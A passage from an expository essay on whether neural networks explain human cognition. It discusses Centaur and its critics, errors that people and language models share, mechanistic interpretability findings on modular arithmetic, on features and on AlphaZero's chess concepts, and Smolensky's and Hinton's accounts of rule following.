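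The researchers turned this suggestion into a formal model and scored it with the Akaike information criterion, which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each adjustable setting, so lower scores are better. The new rule scored 181.7, which beat take-the-best, equal weights and a weighted sum, but Centaur scored 72.5. They therefore looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule predicted badly. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert favoured it.

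So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a blend of two heuristics. The preprint, *Centaur: a foundation model of human cognition* (2024), gives the formula. Each expert's weight is

weight = σ × (take-the-best weight) + (1 − σ) × 1

The take-the-best weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Each weight is larger than the sum of those after it, so the best expert who has a preference always determines the choice. The number σ runs from 0, which gives equal weights, to 1, which gives take-the-best.

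Suppose Expert 1 likes only product A, Experts 2 and 3 like only product B, and Expert 4 likes both. Expert 4 makes no difference, so A's lead is Expert 1's weight minus the weights of Experts 2 and 3. Take-the-best gives A a lead of 1 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Equal weights give 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which puts B ahead. The blend gives 1.25σ − 1, so A leads if σ is above 0.8. When σ is 0.7, B leads by only 0.125, and the model predicts that people will choose almost evenly.

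The blend scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur, and its formula is easy to understand. It is a weighted sum, although Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine heuristics instead of using one. With σ at 0.5, for example, the four weights are 1, 0.75, 0.625 and about 0.56. The weighted sum it beat used the experts' validities (0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6) without correcting them for chance. The result may therefore only show that people favour the best expert more strongly than those numbers imply. The parallel constraint satisfaction model can produce the same preference without heuristics.

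Centaur usefully helped the researchers find a formula that fits people's choices. But a readable formula can leave open how people make those choices, because several processes may produce choices that fit it.

### Critics of Centaur

*Centaur: A model without a theory* praises Psych-101 but makes three objections to the network. Its builders did not test it severely enough on the effects that matter to psychological theories. It lacks the most basic limits of the human mind, so it behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. Even if it did behave like a person, it's unclear what anyone would learn from it, because predicting behaviour successfully does not explain it.

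Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested for such limits. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, on the site Kritik Bakis, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly remember about seven. The researchers could also prompt it to respond in one millisecond. Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock that shows the same time as an analogue one but works quite differently.

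The memory test is a strong objection to calling Centaur a simulation of the mind. People forget most of a long list of digits, but a language model has the whole list in its input and can copy it. This does not show that Centaur's predictions are wrong in experiments where memory matters less.

Other critics suspect that Centaur predicts choices without using information about what the task is. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still did much better than the specialised models. But the remaining text might have been enough to identify the task. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) therefore made more drastic changes to the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one of these tasks, participants decide whether to plant trees in two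 gardens and learn which trees grow well in each.

| What Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the specialised models |
|---|---|
| The record of trials, without instructions | 4 of 4 |
| The record of trials, after an instruction always to answer J | 4 of 4 |
| Only the sequence of choices | 2 of 4 |

A person following the instruction to answer J would do so every time, but Centaur kept predicting the original participants' choices. Liu and Ding conclude that the model does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers.

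The test with the false instruction is good evidence that Centaur does not simulate a person who has read it. The other two tests are easier to explain away. A record of trials can reveal a lot about a task. For example, the record for the gardens states how many points each tree earned or would have earned. And if people tend to repeat their choices, a model that uses this tendency captures something true about them that the specialised models left out. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original text than under any of the three changes, so it does use some of the text.

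Binz and colleagues had already offered evidence that Centaur's likeness to people goes beyond fitting their choices. In one experiment, volunteers predicted moves in simple games well when the players were human and badly when an equation generated the moves. Centaur showed the same difference, correctly predicting 64% of human players' moves and 35% of artificial players' moves. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that it must have picked up something important about human cognition. He may be right, but one would expect a network trained on human choices to do worse on artificial ones anyway.

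Centaur's internal activations were also better than Llama's at predicting brain scans of 94 people playing a version of the game with spaceships, although Centaur had never trained on brain data. For people reading sentences, Centaur's activations were only marginally better. These results show that the activations carry information related to brain activity, but many different mechanisms could carry the same information.

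*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about Centaur, which its builders, Binz and colleagues, present as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition because it replicates behaviour well. They are more modest at the end of their article, where they describe turning the network into a theory as the next step. They also recommend using Centaur to try out experiments on a computer before recruiting people. That use requires only good predictions, but the tests with digits and false instructions show that the predictions can fail when an experiment differs from what Centaur was trained on.

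### Networks small enough to draw

Li Ji-An and Marcelo Mattar, who both worked on the much larger Centaur, and Marcus Benna published a study in *Nature* in 2025 of networks with only one to four units. The networks were recurrent, meaning that their activations at one step feed into the next, so they can use information from earlier choices. Each network learned to predict the choices of a single person or animal in a task with rewards, such as choosing repeatedly between two options that give rewards at different rates. Across six such tasks, the networks often predicted choices better than the standard models and as well as much larger networks.

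A network with one unit stores its memory as a single number. When there are two options, this number can represent how strongly the individual currently prefers A to B. The researchers could then describe everything the network does with four curves on a graph of the change in preference against the current preference. Each curve shows what happens after one combination of choice (A or B) and outcome (rewarded or not rewarded).

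Simple learning theories produce a straight line when the change in an option's value is plotted against its current value. Suppose someone values an option at 0.5, the option gives a reward of 1, and the learning rate is 0.2. The delta rule raises the value by 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1. At a value of 0.9, the same reward raises it by only 0.02. The change shrinks steadily as the value rises because the learning rate stays the same. Some of the networks produced curves instead, so their learning rate depended on the current preference. Standard models had left out this pattern, which the researchers could see in the graph.

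Green's complaint largely does not apply to these networks, because a researcher can say what each unit contributes. A network trained to predict choices therefore does not have to be opaque. However, the tasks had few options and outcomes, and nobody has shown that a handful of units could predict how people judge a sentence or a chess position. The graphs also describe only a regularity in behaviour, and do not show that a person stores the four curves.

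### When people and models make the same mistakes

Centaur's training data included people's mistakes, so it reproduces them, as expected. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave short problems about everyday events to 142 people and 46 language models that had not gone through such training on human choices. In one problem, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The correct answer is "colder", because the soup is not on the stove, but people and models often chose "warmer".

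People were right about 71% of the time, and their success depended on details that should not have mattered. When the soup was replaced with coffee, 79% answered correctly, but fewer than 1% did when it was replaced with stew. People also found it easier to judge whether a city was still north of Ali after he turned around than whether a painting was.

Gemma-4-12B, which was right only 61% of the time, matched people best. The researchers divided the problems into 22 groups by topic and format, and the groups that were hard for people were generally hard for the model too (a correlation of 0.89). Agreement on individual problems within a group was only moderate. A second set of participants later had another try at the problems they had got wrong. They tended to repeat their mistakes and even wrote justifications for them, so carelessness cannot fully explain the errors.

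Shared mistakes are better evidence of a connection than shared correct answers. A child and a calculator can both give 56 for 7 × 8 without having anything else in common. Suppose a person and a model each get 30 questions out of 100 wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would share about 9 (30% of 30). If they share 25, something other than being right must explain the overlap.

A language model that makes the same mistakes as people need not think the way they do. It learns from text that people wrote, so it could pick up their mistakes there. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023), in *Humans in Humans Out*, suggest that it could learn these mistakes even from examples of correct reasoning, if the same habits of thought lead to correct answers in some cases and wrong ones in others. They base this on the erotetic theory of reason, according to which people treat information as raising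 questions and then look for answers.

Suppose you are told "Either Ann is in the kitchen and the kettle is on, or Bob is in the garden and the mower is on," and then learn that Ann is in the kitchen. It doesn't follow that the kettle is on, because Bob could be in the garden with the mower on while Ann is in the kitchen with the kettle off. People are tempted to conclude that it is on anyway. On the erotetic theory, this is because they treat the statement as raising the question of which half is true, and the news about Ann as answering it. The theory is symbolic and still predicts human mistakes, so mistakes that people share with a network are not evidence against symbolic theories. Pinker and Prince found something similar when their rule-forming program produced "speaked".

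Some of the shared mistakes may come from how people and models interpret the questions. Someone who hears about soup and a stove will assume that the stove matters, because speakers seldom mention irrelevant things. People heat soup on a stove, whereas a cup of coffee on a table usually just cools. "Warmer" could therefore be a sensible guess about what the writer meant, and a model trained on ordinary text might learn to make the same guess.

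Studdiford and Lupyan looked for more direct evidence inside the models. Like Yang and colleagues, they swapped the activations of attention heads between similar problems, but one head at a time. The problems differed either in a relation, such as "north" or "south", which changes the correct answer, or in an object, such as "painting" or "mountain", which does not. Some heads had more effect when the relation changed, and others when the object changed. When the researchers switched off groups of heads that responded mainly to objects, the match between Gemma-4-12B and people deteriorated quickly. Switching off the heads that responded mainly to relations reduced that match less than switching off heads at random.

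They conclude that the models resemble people because they match patterns rather than apply an abstract model of the situation. The experiment does show that the heads that respond to objects matter for the resemblance. But removing these heads also reduced the model's accuracy more than removing others did. These heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can disrupt everything that comes later, so part of the effect on the resemblance may be due to general damage.

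The resemblance is also weaker in two of the most capable models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, because they avoided many human mistakes. They were right 90% and 87% of the time, respectively. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that these models also match patterns, but better ones, though they had not examined the internals of either model. They also accept that people can reason abstractly, since someone who gets the problem about the painting wrong can stop, think again and see the error.

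Researchers can check a network against recordings of brain activity that it never trained on. Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025), in *Setting up for failure*, trained recurrent networks to reproduce the characteristic errors that humans and animals make in a cognitive task. Changes in the networks' activations over time correctly predicted several general features of recordings from macaque monkeys. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than matching errors alone, because the recordings could have differed from the networks' activations even if every error matched.

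## Finding rules inside trained networks

Neuroscientists can record only a small sample of a monkey's neurons, but anyone with a copy of an artificial network can read all its weights and activations. Mechanistic interpretability research uses this access to identify the computations behind a trained network's behaviour. Researchers can use it to test Smolensky's hypothesis 8c, which predicts that a description of such a network in everyday concepts will generally be incomplete, informal or imprecise.

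### Early attempts

Some of the first work of this kind was on NETtalk, the 1987 network that learned to pronounce English. Its builders, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg, wanted to know what its 80 hidden units had learned. A letter can stand for several sounds, as C does in "cat" and "city", so for each pairing of a letter with a sound, they averaged each hidden unit's activation over many words. They then used cluster analysis, which joins the two most similar items, then the next most similar, until everything forms a single tree. The two main branches were vowels and consonants. Within these, vowels grouped mainly by letter and consonants more by sound. Three networks that started from different random weights ended up with completely different weights but almost the same tree.

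The tree uses familiar concepts and holds for more than one network. But it is informal, because it shows which sounds a network treats alike but not how the network pronounces a new word.

Researchers used rule extraction to look for a set of if-then rules that would give the same answers as a trained network. In 1993 Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik published a method that produces "M of N" rules, which apply when at least M of N conditions hold. The method groups a unit's weights by size, replaces each weight with its group's average, and drops any group too weak to change the outcome.

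Suppose that a larger version of the unit that recognises Anna has six inputs and a threshold of 4.35.

| Feature | Weight | After grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Curly hair | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Glasses | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Freckles | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Long stride | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Scarf | 0.2 | dropped |
| Rucksack | 0.1 | dropped |

Two of the strong features add up to 4, which is too little, and three add up to 6. The extracted rule is therefore:

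If at least 3 of {curly hair, glasses, freckles, long stride} are present, it is Anna.

The rule agrees with the unit on 62 of the 64 possible combinations of features, so its fidelity is about 97%. One exception is someone with curly hair, glasses, a scarf and a rucksack, who scores 2.1 + 2.0 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 4.4. The unit switches on, although only two of the rule's four features are present. The other exception is the same combination with freckles in place of glasses.

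Fidelity is the extent to which extracted rules give the same answers as the network. Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle listed it in a 1995 survey as one of the standards for judging such rules. It differs from accuracy, because if the network misidentifies a stranger as Anna, a rule with perfect fidelity must do the same. Fidelity also doesn't guarantee an explanation, since a list of all 64 answers would have perfect fidelity without showing how the unit works.

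Towell and Shavlik tested their method on networks that recognise particular stretches of DNA, and the extracted rules came close to the networks' accuracy. But they had built these networks from a set of rules, and assumed that training had not changed what each hidden unit stood for. That assumption fails for a network that develops its own distributed representations, where individual units may not stand for anything we could name in a rule.

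### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, explained in detail how a small network of the second kind works. The network adds two numbers from 0 to 112, starting again from 0 when the total reaches 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. A clock does the same with 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

The network represents each number as an angle, like the position of a clock's hour hand. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The network stores an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine, and combines them using a formula from school trigonometry:

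cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

For 9 and 5, this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. A matching formula for the sine gives 0.87. The angle with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 is 60 degrees, which is correct.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum:

| Possible answer | Angle from the sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 1 |
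| 1 or 3 | 30° | 0.87 |
| 11 or 5 | 90° | 0 |
| 8 | 180° | −1 |

With 113 numbers around one clock, the right answer's neighbours would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network solves this by using five clocks. Adding 1 moves the hand 14/113 of a turn on the first clock, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. The right answer scores 1 on every clock, for a total of 5. If all five count equally, each of its neighbours scores about −2.

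To test this account, Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the network's 512 hidden units with the formulas they had worked out. This raised the network's error by only 3% and left its accuracy unchanged. The network performed much worse when they removed any one of the five clocks from its output. When they kept only the five clocks, its error fell by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly harmful.

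Before it learned this method, the network memorised answers. It trained on 30% of the possible sums and soon got all of those right, but it continued to fail on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it suddenly began to get nearly all of them right, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. The change inside the network was gradual. The clocks began to form after about 1,400 passes, and the jump came when the network lost the answers it had memorised. Its answers to the training sums were right throughout, so they did not reveal the switch from memory to a general method. The same difficulty arises in the debate over whether a speaker forms "walked" by a rule or remembers it.

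The account is formal, very precise and nearly complete, but people don't add 9 and 5 by multiplying cosines, and nothing in the account corresponds to counting or carrying. A network can therefore compute by an exact procedure without following the steps that people would call addition. The familiar rule, to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more, predicts the network's answers but doesn't describe how it reaches them, much as Ohm's law predicted the answers of Smolensky's circuit network.

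This is consistent with 8c, which concerns descriptions in everyday concepts. It is still awkward for Smolensky, because he contrasted such descriptions with unit-by-unit ones, and the description in terms of five clocks is neither. It summarises hundreds of units in a few lines that a mathematician can follow.

### Finding the right terms

Networks also learn to multiply numbers that wrap around in this way, but researchers at first had less success finding the method they use. The networks seemed to use every possible frequency at once, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the mess came from analysing them with a mathematical tool suited to addition.

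The remedy is easiest to see with numbers that wrap around at 7. Each number from 1 to 6 is then a power of 3:

| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Multiplying 2 by 6 means adding their powers, 2 + 3 = 5, and looking up the number with power 5. That number is also 5, which is correct because 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 − 7 = 5. Totals of 6 or more wrap around, with 6 becoming 0, so multiplication becomes addition on a clock with six hours. When the researchers arranged the numbers by their powers, the network's representation looked simple and its hidden units formed clear groups.

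Othello-GPT is a network that learned to predict legal moves in the game Othello from lists of moves alone. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how researchers looked for a record of the board inside it. They trained read-outs to tell from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Simple read-outs, which only take a weighted sum, made many errors. More complicated ones had error rates as low as 1.7%, but a complicated read-out might be computing the position itself rather than finding it in the network. Simple read-outs worked when another team used them to tell whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, because the network represented discs that way rather than by colour.

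These cases make it hard to prove 8c by failing to find an explanation, since a network that looks very complicated in one set of terms may have a short description in another. Agreement between researchers is also hard to reach because the terms have to suit the particular network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites studies in which networks of different designs used very different numbers of frequencies, and in which changing the training settings produced a different mechanism for the same additions. It looks for one abstract method behind all of them. If one exists, it would resemble NETtalk's tree, which stayed much the same when the weights changed.

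### Arithmetic by many small patterns

A network trained only to add is likely to settle on one good method. Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that these models do it quite differently. The researchers studied four models, including GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3, on short problems such as "226 − 68 =".

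The researchers first located the parts of each model that matter for arithmetic. While a model worked on 226 − 68, they replaced the activations of one part with those from another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how far this shifted the model's output from the first answer towards the second. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operation to the end of the problem, where hidden units in the middle and late layers produced the answer. Such a set of parts is called a circuit.

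To see how much of the behaviour the circuit could produce alone, they set everything outside it to its average activation and measured the score of the correct answer. Faithfulness in this sense is

(score with the circuit − score with nothing) ÷ (score with the whole model − score with nothing)

where "nothing" means that every part is set to its average. If the scores were 0.97, 0.2 and 1 for the circuit, nothing and the whole model, faithfulness would be 0.77 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.96. That was the average for the main model they studied, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Only about 200 hidden units in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of them, were needed for high faithfulness.

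They then plotted when each of these units was active. Many had simple patterns. One unit responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the answers in that range. Others responded when a number was even or fell within some interval. None of them could do the subtraction alone, but together they can single out an answer. Suppose three units are active for 226 − 68, and each adds one point to the answers it favours:

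| Answer | From 150 to 180 | From 140 to 160 | Ends in 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 150 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. It works much like the soft constraints in Smolensky's circuit network, since each unit adds support to some answers and the network gives the answer with the most support.

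Their procedure matched 91% of the important units to at least one heuristic. A unit counted as a match if the problems that most activated it overlapped with those the heuristic should cover, with a cut-off of 60%, so the 91% is not the share of the model's arithmetic that the heuristics explain. Switching units off gives better evidence. When the researchers switched off all the units for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Accuracy did not fall further partly because several other heuristics support each answer. In Pythia, another of the models, switching off 25 units per layer, chosen for each problem, reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

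On the problems the model got wrong, the units that applied gave the right answer less support in total than on those it got right, for example because a unit that should respond to even numbers sometimes failed to. The errors were not explained by too few heuristics applying, since slightly more units applied to the problems it got wrong.

Here the explanation does use everyday terms, such as "even" and "between 150 and 180", but as 8c predicts, it leaves out the units that fit no heuristic and describes the others only roughly. One could still call the model rule-based in the way that Albright and Hayes's program was, with many narrow rules of different strengths. But "responds to even numbers" is our summary of what the weights do, not an instruction that a unit contains and the model looks up.

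The researchers chose the categories of heuristic, and they admit that this may impose human ideas on the models. These models also process a number such as 226 as a single item, which makes it hard to work digit by digit as children learn to do. Models that process one digit at a time, or the much more capable ones released since, might calculate differently. However, Pythia showed no sign of a late switch to a general method. Its heuristics appeared early in training and accumulated, whereas in the grokking network the clocks replaced the memorised answers.

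### Concepts as directions

Most concepts are not tied to single units. Beckmann and Queloz explain a widely held hypothesis that a network represents a concept as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activation across many units that can be stronger or weaker. With only two units, the direction for bridges might be (0.6, 0.8). Activations of (1.2, 1.6) have the same proportions at twice the strength. Multiplying each activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the results gives the strength: 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2. The same calculation recovered John from "John loves Mary".

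Two units have room for only two directions at right angles, but a network can fit in more if the directions overlap somewhat. Researchers call this superposition. The overlap causes errors. If the direction for physics is (1, 0), the activations for a bridge also register as physics with a strength of 1.2. Such errors matter less if the two topics rarely occur together, and thresholds can filter out the weaker signals. Large networks have thousands of units per layer, so they have room for a vast number of directions that barely overlap.

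To find the directions, researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the first network's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which may be active at once. Anthropic used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, and found millions of features. One responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in English and other languages. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

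Directions fit the first part of Smolensky's 8b very well, since each concept is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. But his pattern for coffee changed depending on whether the coffee was in a cup or a can, whereas a direction stays the same and the context adds other directions to it. This makes directions more like symbols than Smolensky's patterns were. Directions also help answer Stich, who expected that nothing identifiable inside a network would refer to echidnas. The bridge feature is identifiable, and changing it changes what the model says about bridges.

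The experiment is weaker evidence about what the feature does at normal strength, because ten times the maximum is far outside the model's usual range. Beckmann and Queloz also warn that sparse autoencoders may split one concept into several features, or pick up statistical accidents that the model does not use. And people name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, so "Golden Gate Bridge" is an informal label for a precise list of numbers.

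### Chess concepts without names

The labels become a bigger problem when a network represents something people have no word for. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, the program that learned by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lack.

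AlphaZero combines a network with a search through moves, so the researchers could compare the line of play it chose with lines it considered and rejected. They looked for a direction in the network's activations that scored higher at each point in the chosen line than at the same point in a rejected one. Suppose three units have activations of (2, 1, 3) at one point in the chosen line and (2, 3, 1) at the same point in the rejected line. A direction that counts only the third unit separates the two, because it gives the chosen line a score of 3 and the rejected line a score of 1. Many directions would separate a single pair of lines, so the researchers used many pairs and preferred directions that involve few units.

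The researchers then kept a direction only if it was teachable, meaning that another program improved at similar positions after training on examples of it. The direction also had to be new, meaning that human games did not contain the same information.

In one of their examples, White has a queen and rooks aimed at a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen and moves its pieces to the other side of the board. This plan is slow and takes pressure off the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. The researchers roughly describe the concept as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

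The researchers therefore taught the concepts by example. Four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, tried to solve positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried other positions that called for the same concepts. They chose AlphaZero's moves more often after the lesson than before. With only four players, it is hard to tell whether they had learned particular concepts or just become used to AlphaZero's style, but their comments suggested that they understood the plans.

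The direction is formal and precise but means nothing to a chess player, who can understand the verbal label but can't play by it because it is too vague. Players learn the judgement from examples that don't state it, as Polanyi's medical student learns to apply the textbook at the bedside. This kind of explanation can teach an expert the network's judgement, or something close to it, but it doesn't let anyone else check how the network reached a particular decision. It also covers only concepts that correspond to directions, and Schut and colleagues accept that they may have missed others.

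### How much current explanations capture

The arithmetic circuit's faithfulness of 0.96 is high for a language model, but it measures how well the researchers located the relevant parts, not how well they understood them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports a much lower figure for explanations made of features. Samuel Marks and colleagues had joined features into circuits for tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject, but the circuits that people interpreted were small and had a faithfulness of 0.21. On this measure, they could reproduce about a fifth of the model's performance.

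In 2025 Anthropic researchers built a replacement for a language model that uses readable features in place of the hidden units. For a given input, the replacement produces exactly the same output as the original because an extra term at each step, called an error node, adds back whatever the features failed to capture. The replacement also copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. The exact match therefore does not show how much the features explain, and the researchers use separate scores to measure that.

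*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) finds the strongest evidence in narrow, well-defined behaviours. For example, GPT-2 Small, an early language model, continues "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven groups, each with a different function. According to the review, swapping activations gives strong evidence about causes but takes a lot of computing, while the faster methods needed for large models are less reliable.

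All these figures are for single tasks. To say how much of a model's whole behaviour we can explain, we would first need a list of everything the model does.

### What the findings mean

Beckmann and Queloz think the findings refute the view that language models merely match patterns. On that view, a model relies on statistics about which words follow which, or resembles the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by looking up ready-made replies. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding. A model can connect different descriptions of the same thing, as the bridge feature does. It can keep track of the state of the world, as Othello-GPT does with the board. It can also replace many memorised facts with one compact principle, as the grokking network did. They add that simpler mechanisms still operate alongside these.

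Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, support part of this argument. They call it a fallacy to infer that a model only predicts words from the fact that it was trained to do so. Training shapes a system, but a description of the training doesn't fully describe what the system does. They also describe a more careful sceptic, who accepts that models produce new answers but says the models succeed only on problems similar enough to their training examples.

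The findings refute the view that networks are look-up machines, since a network trained on 30% of the sums could solve the rest. They are weaker evidence against the careful sceptic's view, because the best example of a compact principle comes from a tiny network trained on a single task, while the language models did arithmetic with units that respond to patterns in the numbers. Even Othello-GPT may combine its record of the board with many small heuristics, according to work that Nikankin and colleagues cite. Refuting the sceptic would still not show that the models follow rules, because Smolensky's intuitive processor was not a look-up machine either.

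In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly applies the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. We know that language models learn to predict text, and we know what hardware they run on, but Kelly thinks nobody has adequately described the procedure. Calling it pattern matching is like describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't explain why the river runs where it does. He thinks a catalogue of circuits won't fill the gap either, because listing a system's parts doesn't explain how it works.

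Kelly is right about whole language models, but the gap is not inevitable, because the clocks are an adequate description of a procedure in Marr's sense. He proposes that language models are systems of "representational compression", which may be a good name for what training does but does not yet predict anything as specific as the five clocks. He also assumes that there is a single account to find, but if a system's parts do unrelated jobs, the best description of it may be a list of its parts.

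That points to a more pessimistic possibility, close to what the Dreyfuses expected of human experts. Most of what a large network has learned may have no description much shorter than the network itself. People learn a huge number of particular facts about words, faces and situations, and a network that imitates them may need to store nearly as many. If so, researchers will keep finding short, rough explanations and long, exact ones, but rarely any that are both short and exact. This claim is 8c without the reference to everyday concepts, and it is stronger because it would also rule out explanations like the clocks.

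We should not conclude too soon that a network's judgements have no short explanation, because multiplication networks seemed just as hard to explain until someone found the right terms. But arithmetic in language models gives the idea some support. Llama 3 used about 3,200 important hidden units for each of four operations whose rules fit in a few pages of a schoolbook, and nearly half the important units for each operation were not important for the others. If language models need that many units for a subject with simple rules, we should not expect a short account of how they judge that "She explained me the problem" sounds wrong.

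## Step-by-step reasoning and stated reasons

A language model can also write reasons for its answers, and many current models write pages of reasoning before they answer. If those written steps produce the answer, they might provide the short explanation that studies of hidden units rarely find. Connectionists had to think about step-by-step reasoning from the start, because people can follow instructions as well as judge intuitively.

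### Following a rule by completing patterns

In *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation*, Smolensky (1987) proposed that a single network does both intuitive processing and conscious rule interpretation. He could instead have attached an ordinary rule-following program to a network to interpret the rules. But he thought this hybrid left it unclear how the two parts would communicate, how practice would move a skill from one to the other, and why people make mistakes when they apply rules.

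The network must first be able to process language, which Smolensky regards as an intuitive skill. It represents a sentence as a pattern of activation, and its weights can store many such patterns so that part of one brings back the rest. Some of these sentences can be rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". When a situation activates the pattern for a condition, the network retrieves the whole rule. The language system then carries out the action as if a teacher had just spoken the sentence. The action changes the situation, which brings back another rule, and so on.

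A small example shows how weights can complete a pattern. Five units represent a condition and three represent an action, and each is either on (+1) or off (−1). The network has stored two rules:

| | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | + + + + + | + + − |
| Rule 2 | + + − − + | − + + |

The weight between a condition unit and an action unit is the product of their values in Rule 1 plus the product of their values in Rule 2. The weights into the three action units are (0, 0, 2, 2, 0), (2, 2, 0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, −2, −2, 0). In the situation + + + + −, which fits neither condition exactly, the action units receive 2 + 2 = 4, 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 and −2 − 2 = −4, so the first two switch on and the third switches off. This is the action of Rule 1, whose condition matches the situation at four of the five units, while Rule 2's condition matches at only two.

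Resemblance therefore determines which rule the network retrieves, and Smolensky points out that this makes the choice of rule intuitive. A network made only of units and weights can still follow an explicit rule, because its weights can re-create a sentence they don't contain. The network then uses that sentence as a cook uses a memorised recipe.

Smolensky also explains why experts stop using the rules they learned. Each time the network follows a rule, ordinary learning strengthens the direct connections from situations to actions. Eventually these connections produce the action before the memory can retrieve the first rule. A half-trained network skips some rules and still recalls others. Smolensky suggests that people are conscious only of patterns that stay stable for about a tenth of a second. A recalled rule has to stay stable that long while the network carries it out, but the direct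 connections produce no such pattern, so people become less aware of the steps with practice.

Rules can also speed up learning. When a network makes a mistake, it can receive the right answer but can't be told which rule it broke, so it has to spread the correction over many weights. Smolensky thought that identifying the broken rule might greatly reduce the training a network needs.

Touretzky (1987), in *Issues in Symbol Processing*, mentions a network that he and Hinton had already built to run if-then rules, but those rules operated on triples of symbols, not English sentences. Smolensky's account of rules in ordinary language was only a plan, though a fairly detailed one.

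### One settling or several

Hinton distinguished intuition from reasoning differently. *Inference and reasoning* (2016) quotes the definitions from his 1990 article on part-whole hierarchies. In an "intuitive" inference, the network settles once, with some units representing the premises and others the conclusion. In a "rational" inference, the network settles several times in sequence and changes what its units represent between settlings.

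By this definition, an inference that proceeds in order is not necessarily rational. Smolensky's circuit network reached the parts of its answer one after another, but its inference was intuitive because the network settled only once and its units kept the same meanings.

Hinton (1988), in *Representing part-whole hierarchies in connectionist networks*, describes a room with a picture of another room on its wall. While someone looks at the real room, the picture is a detail and takes up few units. When they turn to the picture, they need everything they know about rooms to understand it. That knowledge is in the connections of the main network, so the depicted room has to take over the units that represented the real one. The network then needs a way to recover the earlier pattern, and Hinton suggested storing it briefly in a second set of weights that change quickly and soon fade.

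Hinton was tempted to equate each such change with one step in a train of thought. With practice, the network develops compact descriptions that let it do more in a single settling, so it needs fewer steps. The same problem can therefore call for either kind of inference. Hinton compared this to a computer chip that multiplies 32-bit numbers in one instruction but needs a program for 33-bit numbers. Similarly, most adults know 7 × 8 from memory but have to work out 47 × 68.

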